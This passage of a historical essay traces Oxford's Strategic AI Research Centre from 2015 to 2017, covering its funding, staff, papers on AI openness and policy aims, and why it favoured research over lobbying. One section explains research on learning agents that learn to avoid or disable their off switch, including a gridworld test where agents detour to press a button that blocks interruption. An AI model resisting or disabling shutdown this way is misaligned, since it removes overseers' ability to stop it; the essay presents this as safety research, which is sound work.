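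Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, though it later gave the total as $6.5 million. It kept another $4 million for whatever came to look most promising. Musk had supplied $10 million of the $11 million, so the other funder, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, must have given about $1 million.

Most of the awards were small, and many were technical. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI, planned to study how a system could act cautiously in situations its designers had not foreseen. Owain Evans of FHI wanted machines to learn what people value by watching them, while allowing for people's procrastination and mistakes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another FHI researcher, proposed a model for deciding which safety projects to fund first. SAIRC received $1.5 million, over a fifth of the total, while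 the other 36 awards averaged about $150,000.

The largest award therefore went to a long-standing associate of FLI's founders. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a thorough academic review, and few other groups could have run such a centre in 2015. Still, the award is weaker evidence of outside approval than a grant from a funder with no ties to the field.

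### Three sums and two dates

FLI reported the grant as $1.5 million and the two universities reported it as £1 million. These are the same sum, since $1.5 million was worth about £960,000 in July 2015. Some accounts give $1.8 million as the total for all FHI researchers. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) explains the difference. It mentions two further awards to FHI, for Cotton-Barratt and Evans, which would add $300,000 if each was about average for the round. But the $1.8 million includes Cambridge's part of the centre, so FHI itself received less.

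SAIRC's start could be dated to 2015, when it had money and a name, or to 2016, when it first had its own staff. FLI awarded the money in July 2015 and expected most projects to begin by September. *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*, which advertised for an AI policy fellow at SAIRC and a technical safety researcher, had a January 2016 deadline, and the new researchers arrived later that year.

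According to Oxford's announcement, the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. That was probably true, but the field was very small. FLI planned to pay its grants over up to three years, so SAIRC had about £320,000 a year for two universities. That would pay for about four researchers at FHI's 2014 cost of £77,000 each per year.

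Much of the new money replaced funding from FutureTech and the Amlin project, which had paid for most of FHI's work and were both ending. More importantly, the new funders had different priorities, so FHI no longer had to study insurance models to pay for its work on AI.

### Two grants from outside the circle

In August 2015, the European Research Council, which funds academic research across Europe, made Bostrom a larger award, worth €2 million (then about £1.5 million). His subject was the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from an activity that might do great harm until science has settled whether it is safe. In the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom objects that the research needed to settle the question is sometimes itself dangerous, as when scientists test a way of cooling the planet by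 trying it. He adds that the rule ignores moral uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how much people owe to future generations, which may matter more to the decision than the remaining scientific doubts.

Machine intelligence was one of three planned case studies, alongside geoengineering and biotechnology, but in practice it took up much more of the project. *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, published on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, covers the year to March 2021. It lists a long report on AI by Eric Drexler, a workshop on AI values and planned work on how AI might affect the balance between attack and defence. By then the team had replaced geoengineering with information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. Bostrom had used the Martin School's money similarly, working mostly on AI under a broad remit.

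This grant is good evidence that a university base was valuable. The council awards its money to researchers at European host institutions, so MIRI in California could not have held the grant. The council was also less closely connected to Bostrom's friends than FLI was.

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, made the largest grant, giving Cambridge £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute describes the centre as led by Cambridge, with "spokes" at Oxford under Bostrom, at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, and at Imperial College London. FHI received only part of the grant, but Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that it would let FHI "significantly further scale up" its research.

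By its own count, FHI had around 24 people by the end of 2016, a third more than a year earlier. This figure includes research associates and support staff, so it is not strictly comparable with the twelve staff of April 2014. FHI also raised £1.4 million in new pledges during 2016.

### What the centre promised and what it produced

In the summary they submitted for the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Bostrom's team proposed to "develop policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others". They warned that "unregulated and unconstrained development" could be dangerous, partly because of irresponsible governments and partly because of the technology itself. Policy on nuclear fission had often come after the technology was in use, but the centre was to "formulate, analyze, and test" regulation for superintelligence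 before anyone could build it.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* reports that FHI had hired two researchers for SAIRC, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage. Leike worked on the mathematics of learning agents. He moved to DeepMind before the end of the year but remained an FHI associate. Brundage, one of the better critics of the strategy chapters in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, came to work for Bostrom as the policy fellow. By the end of 2016, Brundage had a game-theoretic model of openness in AI and was turning it into a computer simulation.

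Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists three publications for the centre: Bostrom's paper on openness, Armstrong's paper with DeepMind on interrupting learning agents, and a draft by Toby Ord on the lessons of the atomic bomb. Ord compared the development of the bomb with that of AI, covering subjects including secrecy, competition between states, the mobilisation of resources and scientists' role in controlling what they invent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had accepted the paper, but it was still a draft at the end of the year.

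There were also two workshops in Oxford. The first was a week-long workshop on the control problem in May 2016, to which MIRI sent ten people. Participants also discussed whether countries could build advanced AI together, as they had built the International Space Station. FHI and CSER ran the other, a four-day workshop on policies for responsible AI development, where participants classified risks and discussed international governance and surveillance.

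Other work was at an early stage. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was writing about "warning shots", and Anders Sandberg had drafted a research agenda on information hazards. Ord was working on a second paper, on arms races, in which he suggested that rational players might have strong incentives to avoid a race to the precipice. This was more hopeful than the result Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had reached in 2013, presumably because the assumptions were different. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Carrick Flynn of FHI set up a research group on the global politics of AI, with eleven members and more than thirty volunteers.

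This was respectable output for a centre's first full year, but it included no policy that a government could have enacted, though FHI staff did give evidence to parliaments. Kumar's page also has an essay from 2018 or later in which Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme that grew out of SAIRC, said the team still lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Either the proposal promised too much or its writers underestimated the groundwork needed. The centre's main papers show some of that groundwork.

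### Should AI research be open?

In December 2015 Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI, a laboratory named for its principle of openness. Musk said that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it. Four months later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) explained why this approach might be a mistake. It was the first major paper from SAIRC, which had received money from Musk.

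Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean that a developer publishes its source code and scientific ideas as promptly as it can. He thought this was good in the short term, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. The medium-term effects are harder to judge, because a company that must give away its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. It would still have some reason to, since it might sell services that go with its free software, and the best young researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation. Open research also wastes less effort on duplication and patent disputes.

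Bostrom concluded that a laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of forcing everyone to be open was unclear. Faster progress seemed good to him in the short and medium term. Road accidents, for example, killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths.

In the long term he thought the main effect would be on the race to build superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom gives two reasons why this is dangerous:

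- The leader can't pause. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI works. A leader with a two-year advantage can do this work and still finish first. In a close race, the leader would hand its place to somebody less careful.
- The leader can't accept a handicap. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of its rivals can afford to use it.

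The 2013 race model indicates how large these effects could be. Sharing code brings teams' capabilities closer together, which corresponds to a lower µ in the model. With two teams, full enmity and every team's capability public, lowering µ from 4 to 1 nearly triples the risk of disaster. Openness also lets more teams compete.

But if developers commit to sharing the benefits, openness may also lower enmity, which makes the race safer. In the two-team model with public capabilities, the risk depends only on µ divided by enmity. If openness halves µ, it must also halve enmity to keep the risk the same. Nobody knows which effect would be larger in practice, but it is easier to imagine published code spreading quickly than enmity between rivals falling by half.

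Bostrom accepted Musk's point that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future, but it also makes it less likely that a single authority will be able to solve global problems. He worried about technologies that make attack cheaper than defence. If many independent groups could make an organism that would wreck the natural environment, one of them would probably release it sooner or later.

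Bostrom questioned some people's hope that many AI systems of similar power would keep one another in check. He replied that competition within our species did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Open development might also make the systems less varied, since laboratories that copy the same code will copy the same faults.

His best argument for openness concerns safety research. Developers can measure how capable their systems are, but they can easily fool themselves about how safe they are, so outside criticism should help safety more than it helps performance. He therefore recommended openness about some things and not others:

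| What developers share | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good | Probably harmful late in the race |
| Safety methods and known risks | Good | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed, as it helps people prepare but may sharpen the race |
| Goals and plans for governing the project | Good | Good |

A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing its research now and keeping later work secret. Much of what it publishes early would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But Bostrom noticed that if a developer can reverse its policy, its rivals have no assurance that it will share in the end, which removes one of the main reasons for being open.

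The paper did not settle the matter even among people worried about AI. In *Clopen AI*, FLI co-founder Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement within the AI safety community and said many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create general AI. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on a close race being worse than a monopoly. A reader who does not trust any laboratory with a long lead could accept the whole argument about pausing and still prefer openness.

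He had shown the draft to DeepMind's founders, whom he thanked for comments. Few philosophers had such access. DeepMind was also one of the companies that stood to gain from an argument against complete openness.

The issue is now more pressing. Bostrom's list of what a developer might share did not include the trained model, but today developers argue mostly over "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Releasing these gives rivals the results of expensive training as well as the method, so computing power separates competitors less than Bostrom expected. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers still have no common standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes basing openness on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks, which is close to what Bostrom's approach would imply.

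### What to want from policy

*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, came closer to the subject of the original proposal in December 2016. Its desiderata are the aims that deserve more weight than usual if superintelligence is coming.

People's existing political disagreements made this difficult. By 2018 Bostrom and colleagues were calling their solution a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point on a map. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way somebody who holds it should move if superintelligence is coming. For example, however much weight a person gives to economic equality today, the prospect of enormous wealth may be a reason to give it more.

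This approach sets aside the old disagreements without resolving them. Suppose one person gives equality a weight of 10 and another gives it 50, and both accept that superintelligence adds 20. Their weights are now 30 and 70, still 40 apart. The approach can show that a policy goes in the right direction, but not how far it should go.

The 2018 version groups twelve desiderata under four headings:

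| Heading | What would be unusual | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous gains are possible, but so are accidents, races and upheaval | Rapid progress, AI safety, drastic measures if needed to prevent a global catastrophe, and an orderly transition |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, nobody knows who will win, and there may be vast wealth to share | Benefits for everyone, some generosity towards many different values, and continuity |
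| Population | People could copy digital minds cheaply, and some of these minds might suffer | Protection for digital minds, and coordinated decisions about creating new ones |
| Process | Events may be fast, technical and unfamiliar | Wisdom and technical understanding, quick decisions, and adaptable rules |

The arguments about allocation are probably the most persuasive. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a dangerous superintelligence, she shares the risk, so in fairness she should also share the benefits. They also point out that nobody yet knows who will build it. Most people would rather have a guaranteed share than a small chance of owning everything, so agreeing now to share the gains would suit nearly everyone.

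Generosity would cost relatively little in a much richer world. Paying every person $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's output in 2017, but only about 5 per cent of output if the economy doubled six times. Whether the rich gave anything at all would then matter much more than whether they gave 1 or 10 per cent.

Familiar principles could fail in other cases too. If digital minds had votes and could copy themselves, a candidate's supporters could multiply before an election. A democracy would have to deny some digital minds the vote, limit copying or let people with money buy influence by creating voters. Consent would also mean less if an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if they had help from a qualified AI adviser.

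Some of the aims conflict. Rapid progress leaves less time for safety work, and decisions imposed quickly on the whole world leave little time for public debate. The measures to prevent catastrophe might include intensive global surveillance, which many people would see as catastrophic in itself. Bostrom and colleagues allow for surveillance only if nothing milder would avert disaster, but somebody would have to decide when that was the case.

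The paper states that concrete policies need further work, but it works well as a list of questions for new researchers. A reader who summarised it on LessWrong, in *Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, could not tell what it was for. Their best guess was that Bostrom was starting a policy group with Dafoe as its head. That is plausible, since Dafoe later directed FHI's Governance of AI Program with Bostrom.

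### A robot that ignores its off switch

The centre's most widely reported paper dealt with a narrower problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If an operator sometimes has to stop it, the program may learn to avoid being stopped, perhaps by disabling its off switch.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Its owners only want to keep it dry, but the shutdowns lower its average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors.

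Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI proposed to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as if it had decided to stop. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods both estimate how good an action is by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next, but they judge what comes next differently:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action the robot could take next.
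- Sarsa uses the value of the action it actually takes next.

A robot that uses Q-learning values the outdoor job at 1 even if somebody sometimes stops it, because carrying a box remains the best thing it could do there. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its average, which lowers the value to 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After many interruptions, a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, and it has no reason to avoid or seek out the switch.

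One condition of the proof is that the switch must sometimes fail early in training, because an agent that people always stop in the same place may never learn what it should do there. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the switch works 90 per cent of the time after the agent has visited a place 100 times, and 99 per cent after 10,000 visits. This is acceptable in a simulation but unwise for a machine near people. The proof also concerns what happens in the very long run, and it assumes that the designers have given the agent the right rewards.

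Orseau and Armstrong also proved that even an ideal agent, one that learns to behave optimally in every predictable environment a computer could simulate, can be made not to resist interruption. No real computer could run such an agent. Bostrom had expected a superintelligent machine to resist being switched off, but the proof shows that great ability does not make this unavoidable. It does not show whether developers will build agents that don't resist.

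Other researchers turned the idea into a standard test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a simple agent that moves around a grid where it may be interrupted, and that can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Agents trained with Sarsa or policy gradient methods have an incentive to take the detour, while those trained with Q-learning do not. Developers now commonly use policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, to train language models, so the original result does not apply to today's systems without further work.

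The paper also reflected how close FHI and DeepMind had become. Their researchers met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical safety, alternating between Oxford and London. More than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper, and two of DeepMind's founders pinned it to the top of their Twitter pages. In FHI's announcement (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016), Armstrong said there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community". Publishing at a respected machine learning conference, with a co-author from a leading company, was a good way to raise that awareness.

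### A centre or a grant?

It is less clear that SAIRC deserves credit for the paper. Armstrong had been at FHI since 2011, and the investor Alexander Tamas funded his fellowship. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) also introduced him as a MIRI associate. FHI, MIRI, DeepMind and SAIRC could all claim the paper, and it might well have appeared without SAIRC.

The other papers also had mixed funding. A 2019 correction to Bostrom's published article on openness credits the European Research Council. The desiderata paper credits both the council and FLI, and is listed among the results of the council's project. Researchers often combine grants like this, and it does not mean that anyone misused the money. But the overlap makes it impossible to say what SAIRC's $1.5 million paid for on its own, beyond the posts for Brundage and Leike.

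In Oxford, SAIRC was mainly a grant that enlarged FHI and gave its strategy work a name. The job advertisement placed the centre inside FHI, its new researchers counted as FHI staff, and most of the people on its list of projects had worked at FHI before the grant. SAIRC did have some marks of a separate body. It had a logo, and *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017) lists Bostrom as director of SAIRC first and director of FHI second. Being part of FHI suited a small project, because a separate centre would have spent part of the money for its four salaries on administration.

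Cambridge's involvement is the best reason for calling SAIRC more than that. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI before he ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), led SAIRC jointly with Bostrom, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). CSER co-hosted the workshop on responsible development and helped plan another for February 2017, on how criminals and hostile states might use AI. FHI expected people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to attend. But all three papers on Kumar's list came from Oxford, and the grant announcements give no breakdown of the money by university.

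Kumar lists one project of Cambridge's own, setting up the Leverhulme centre, which was supposed to "greatly leverage" SAIRC's work. SAIRC deserves only a little credit for the centre. CSER and CRASSH, another Cambridge research centre, developed the proposal, and the Leverhulme Trust approved it within five months of FLI's announcement, so the two centres had probably begun work on it before SAIRC had any money.

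Cambridge was by then raising large sums without Oxford's help. The year before, CSER had been short of money for its first postdoctoral researcher, but in October 2015 it began a three-year project, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, with about $2.7 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. That was nearly twice what the two universities were sharing through SAIRC. The Leverhulme centre opened a year later, with Stephen Hawking due to speak at the launch. Business Standard's *British artificial intelligence hub opens* reported that the centre's subjects would range from smartphones and robot surgeons to military robots. This was a much broader programme than Bostrom had proposed for SAIRC.

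## Why research came before a campaign for laws

By the end of 2016 FHI had money for AI strategy, a named centre and a list of aims for policy, but it was not asking any government to pass a particular law on AI. What FHI staff said at the time supports a narrow explanation, which is that they thought it was too early for governments to act and that a little money would achieve more in research than in a policy push, an organised effort to win specific laws, regulations or treaties. A broader explanation is that FHI's philosophers did research because that is what philosophers usually do, and someone justified it later. Another is that a university could build a field in ways that a policy push could not, but staff hardly mentioned this at the time.

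### Reasons given at the time

On 4 May 2015 Bostrom discussed research funding with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), record his view that AI safety was too young for anyone to know which approach would work, and that the best one might be something nobody had thought of yet. He suggested choosing capable people rather than promising projects, for instance by paying someone to work on safety for two years and then looking at what they had done. He also wanted donors to favour the stranger and more distant problems, because other funders would pay for research useful to near-term AI anyway.

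He argued for recruiting partly because AI safety was so much smaller than AI development. If 100 talented people joined each field, he expected the overall effect to be clearly good, even if faster AI was itself bad for humanity. With, say, 50 people already in safety and 10,000 in development, safety would triple in size and development would grow by 1 per cent.

The notes don't mention laws on AI. Their only regulatory proposal is Bostrom's suggestion that research on how much stress fish suffer could lead to rules for treating them better, so in that example research comes before regulation. The notes don't mention lobbying either, but this means little because Open Philanthropy was asking about research.

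Bostrom was more direct the same year in The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*, where the reporter summarised him as thinking it premature to involve governments in international symposiums or global treaties. He reasoned that three more people or another million dollars might make a real difference to the control problem, but he found it hard to see how they would make the world more peaceful. He hoped that people who cared about humanity's long-term future would join the field early, because they would shape its culture. He also said he did not want AI research to stop.

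Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme, gave a fuller argument in September 2017, in advice to people who hoped to work on AI policy. He wrote in a personal capacity, though Brundage, Dafoe and other colleagues commented on his draft. Flynn thought the field most needed people who could break huge, confused questions into parts that other researchers could study. He called this "disentanglement" and considered Bostrom very good at it. He thought most work on getting policies adopted would have to wait until more disentanglement had been done.

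Flynn's other reason was that policy mistakes are hard to undo. It is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, and it is easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He advised most readers to prepare for a later policy push by building their skills and finding influential jobs, especially in the American government, so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. He later said he no longer endorsed the piece.

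None of these statements compares a university with a campaign. The closest is Bostrom's 2011 comparison of FHI with the Singularity Institute, and even there he valued a university partly as a way into government. Most of the other advantages people now attribute to the university were reconstructed in hindsight, some by Sandberg after FHI had closed.

### What a university could offer

Credibility with AI researchers is the most plausible of these advantages, because many of them dismissed concerns about AI risk. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) describes a meeting of about twenty leading researchers that the main professional association for AI held in February 2009. One group at the meeting was sceptical that there would be an "intelligence explosion" or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and suggested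 telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. Beckstead and Ord complained that the association had invited nobody who was worried and had not explained why the worries were wrong.

According to Sandberg, practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, so FHI took part in AI conferences and published there. In 2016 Jan Leike won the best student paper award at the conference where Orseau and Armstrong presented their work on off switches. A campaign for laws would probably have gone badly, because it would have meant asking those practitioners to accept legal limits on their work before most of them believed there was a problem.

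But researchers could publish good theorems without a university. At the same conference, Leike and two researchers from MIRI, a private institute, presented a solution to an old problem in game theory, and Orseau worked for a company. Oxford's help probably mattered more in earlier years, when FHI had few technical results to show and needed AI researchers to accept its invitations.

A university research institute can also bring people together. In February 2016, twenty academics and policymakers from five countries met in Oxford to discuss how to govern existential risks. Researchers from FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, then went to Helsinki to talk to Finnish government agencies and attend meetings at the president's office. FHI also received visitors that year from the Singaporean prime minister's office, Japan's trade ministry and the French parliament.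 Officials can visit a university without seeming to take a side, but if they visit a campaign, people may assume they support it or are being lobbied.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity, organised the most important meeting of the period, in Puerto Rico. Think tanks could attract the same speakers. The institute lists Bostrom and Stuart Russell among those at an event on AI that Policy Exchange, a London think tank, organised with CSER. Both events had ties to universities, since CSER belonged to Cambridge and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, was a professor at MIT. The involvement of professors seems to have mattered much more than whether a university was the host.

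A university could also employ people whose work fitted no discipline. Bostrom's idea of paying people for two years and then judging the results was close to FHI's practice. Sandberg says it hired on contracts of two or three years, partly because firing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", and renewed perhaps 30 per cent of them. Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, arrived on a three-week contract as a temporary office manager and was managing the strategy programme about two years later. A campaign would have needed people who could lobby, draft bills and talk to the press, and would have had little reason to fund Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb.

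Oxford was an awkward employer for unusual researchers. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments from disciplines that belonged to other faculties, and that insisting on a conventional academic background kept out some good candidates. MIRI had no such rules. Unusual researchers most needed someone willing to pay them for several years without knowing what they would produce. At FHI, the first person to do this was James Martin, whose money reached them through the university.

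Research had a clearer advantage over a campaign in winning academic grants. A campaign could not have applied for Bostrom's European Research Council grant and would have had little hope of a share in Leverhulme's. Such grants were also broad, which suited FHI's move towards AI.

Applying for academic grants took a lot of time. Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no studies showing that longer applications led to better decisions. He said that when he once raised this with someone at a funding agency, they replied that other agencies required applications twice as long. A long process protects the agency, which can point to it when somebody criticises a grant. A campaign would have avoided these applications by going to private donors, who became much more generous from 2015. Open Philanthropy was FHI's own biggest funder in later years. Access to academic money therefore mattered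 most before 2015, when few rich people had heard of the problem.

The last advantage is the freedom to change one's mind. Bostrom could reverse his view of how soon superintelligence should arrive and say so in a lecture. In May 2015 he was still unsure whether better surveillance and lie detection would make the world safer, and his colleagues were studying the question. Flynn had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, competition law, government regulation and even public attention to AI risk might do harm, and that invasive surveillance and greater corporate concentration might do good. He stressed that people offered these arguments tentatively, to explore what might be true. A campaign could hardly question its own main demand this way in public, because its donors and members would have supported it for that demand and its opponents would quote any doubts it expressed.

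Yet researchers who keep their options open may never settle on a position, and governments will act without them. A reader who said he had an inside view of Washington made this point in reply to Flynn. American think tanks were already hiring people to work on AI, and officials had noticed Vladimir Putin's recent remarks about its strategic importance. He argued that if the people who had thought hardest about AI said nothing, the result would be "less considered policy", and whoever had spoken first would have more influence later. He thought it better to make small, reversible mistakes early than large ones later. He seems right about timing, but it is less clear, as he admitted, that anyone in 2017 could tell which mistakes would be reversible.

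Another reader doubted that outsiders could work out good policy by reasoning at all. He said that if ten clever people theorised about how the medical establishment works, someone with years of experience in it could refute them in minutes. On this view, researchers who wanted to influence governments should have spent more time inside them. Flynn's advice to take government jobs partly answers this objection, but few of the people doing strategy research at FHI in 2016 had that experience.

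### Was there a law to ask for?

All five advantages would have mattered less if FHI had known what it wanted governments to do. Flynn thought nobody could yet say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should pay for accidents even when they have not been careless. He could think of only three or four recommendations that looked good whatever the answers: governments should pay for safety research, commit to the common good principle, avoid arms races, and perhaps also fund joint projects in neutral countries.

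A law to prevent an AI arms race would have to specify how to prevent it. Brundage, commenting on the draft, agreed that races were probably bad but saw many possible ways to prevent them and no good way to choose among them. A large international project might leak information and turn AI into a political dispute. Governments could instead offer money and computing power to existing developers that accepted inspections, but this would have its own drawbacks.

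In a document that Flynn quoted, Allan Dafoe compared the whole task to building a city. Somebody has to find out the price and strength of steel, which stands for the technical possibilities. Somebody has to understand what developers, residents and businesses want, and where their interests clash. Somebody then has to plan a good city and, as a separate job, write the rules for building it. Dafoe expected people doing each kind of work to draw on the others, so he was not saying that laws must come last. But the comparison helps explain why a researcher would hesitate to start with laws.

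Owen Cotton-Barratt's $119,670 grant from the 2015 round was partly for working out what people in AI safety should ask policymakers to do (Kumar, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, 2016), which suggests that FHI did not yet know. In June 2017, Wiblin still presented the need for a treaty against an AI arms race as an open question (*Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, 2017). In a talk the same year, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" and said that designing and enacting global policy would take much work.

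In 2018 or later, Jade Leung plainly acknowledged that FHI's governance team had no firm policy recommendations. She explained in the essay on Kumar's page that much of the team's work was still about framing the questions. Dafoe thought the research community would probably be much larger within two years.

Leung's remark confirms that FHI did not have a good law in mind that it was choosing not to push for. It also counts against the view that research is the quickest way to good policy, since developing policies for governments had been SAIRC's stated aim about three years earlier. Progress may have been slow partly because so few people were working on the problem. Sebastian Farquhar, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, found that strategy, outreach and policy work had not kept up with the growth of AI safety research as a whole.

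British politicians were in no hurry to regulate AI either. According to UK Tech News (2016), Tania Mathias, the acting chair of the House of Commons science committee, thought in October 2016 that it was "too soon" for rules covering the whole AI sector. A campaign might have changed her mind, but it would have started with a committee that was interested in AI and did not want to regulate it yet.

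### Advice to governments

FHI did have ideas for laws, however, and had published some of them three years before Flynn wrote. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) was a policy brief by seven researchers, including Bostrom, Beckstead, Ord and Cotton-Barratt. It covered synthetic biology, geoengineering, home manufacturing of dangerous goods, and artificial general intelligence. Among the proposals were these:

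- Research institutes in dangerous fields would have to insure themselves against a catastrophic accident.
- Researchers in the most dangerous areas would have to join a central register.
- Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen the orders and check who their customers were.
- Scientists would have a government contact to whom they could report safety worries anonymously.
- Governments would subsidise safe virtual environments for developing and testing AI.

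Only the last was specific to AI, but a campaigner could easily have turned the insurance rule or the register into a bill on AI laboratories. The seven researchers, however, wrote that many of the risks were too unknown, and some too distant, for anyone to be sure of policies aimed at a specific outcome. They therefore wanted governments mainly to learn more and to be ready to act quickly.

They did put a price on the problem. The world's output was then $70 trillion a year. If it never grew, and people valued each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, all future output would be worth 70 ÷ 0.03, or about $2,300 trillion. The researchers took the chance of a technological catastrophe as 10 per cent over a century, or 0.1 per cent a year, and assumed that one would destroy a tenth of this value:

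$2,300 trillion × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ $230 billion a year

They rounded this down to "at least $200 billion". The 10 per cent came from people who had chosen to attend FHI's own 2008 conference on global catastrophes, so it is a weak basis for a budget. The sum is also the value of removing the risk completely, which none of the proposals would do.

FHI was more willing to propose specific rules for biology than for AI. In March 2016 Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie developed the insurance idea into a paper proposing that laboratories carry liability insurance for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, so that the laboratories would bear the cost of the risk. They were prepared to recommend a particular rule when they understood the activity well enough, which is good evidence that their caution about AI laws came from uncertainty about AI rather than a dislike of regulation.

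Ord and Beckstead's chapter for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser begins by arguing for worrying more about technology than about nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of destroying humanity in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent, so the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500. There is no comparable record of safety for nuclear weapons or for technologies that do not yet exist.

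On AI, Beckstead and Ord contrasted the sceptical 2009 meeting with the survey that Müller and their colleague Bostrom had conducted of the most cited researchers. They warned readers not to take the survey's probabilities at face value, because AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in predicting their effects on society, and because so few of them had answered. They concluded that a government could not rule out a genuine risk and should include long-term AI in its horizon scanning, the routine search for future problems. This was a very mild request to ministers, which probably helped it get into an official publication.

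In October 2015, the same year he called international symposiums premature, Bostrom spoke at the United Nations about AI and international security. The two are consistent if he went to explain the problem rather than to propose a treaty. But FHI was still talking to governments well before it thought they should act.

FHI's closest contact with lawmaking came in 2016. The House of Commons science committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI on 22 March, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), and Cotton-Barratt gave written and oral evidence. The committee's report of 12 October recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles for developing and using AI, advise the government and encourage public discussion. The commission would be based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data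 science, as Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* reported. The committee cited Cotton-Barratt's oral evidence and a written submission from the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The government replied on 16 January 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute told its supporters that ministers had announced their intention to create the commission. The reaction that the Royal Society (2017) published the day after the reply was vaguer. In it, two professors welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. No commission of that name followed, but in November 2017 the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on data as well as AI. The centre did part of what the committee had wanted the commission to do. FHI was one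 of several groups that could claim some influence, since the two professors were leading a project on data governance for the Royal Society and the British Academy.

FHI also answered a White House request for information on AI in 2016. Brundage met officials at the European Commission, and Niel Bowerman gave evidence on the ethics of AI to a European Parliament committee. In its review of the year, FHI said it "continues to advocate" to governments, and Sandberg later wrote that its approach favoured "a form of advocacy" once researchers had found something important. But FHI had no bill, no coalition behind one and no staff whose job was to get one passed.

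### The university's own claim

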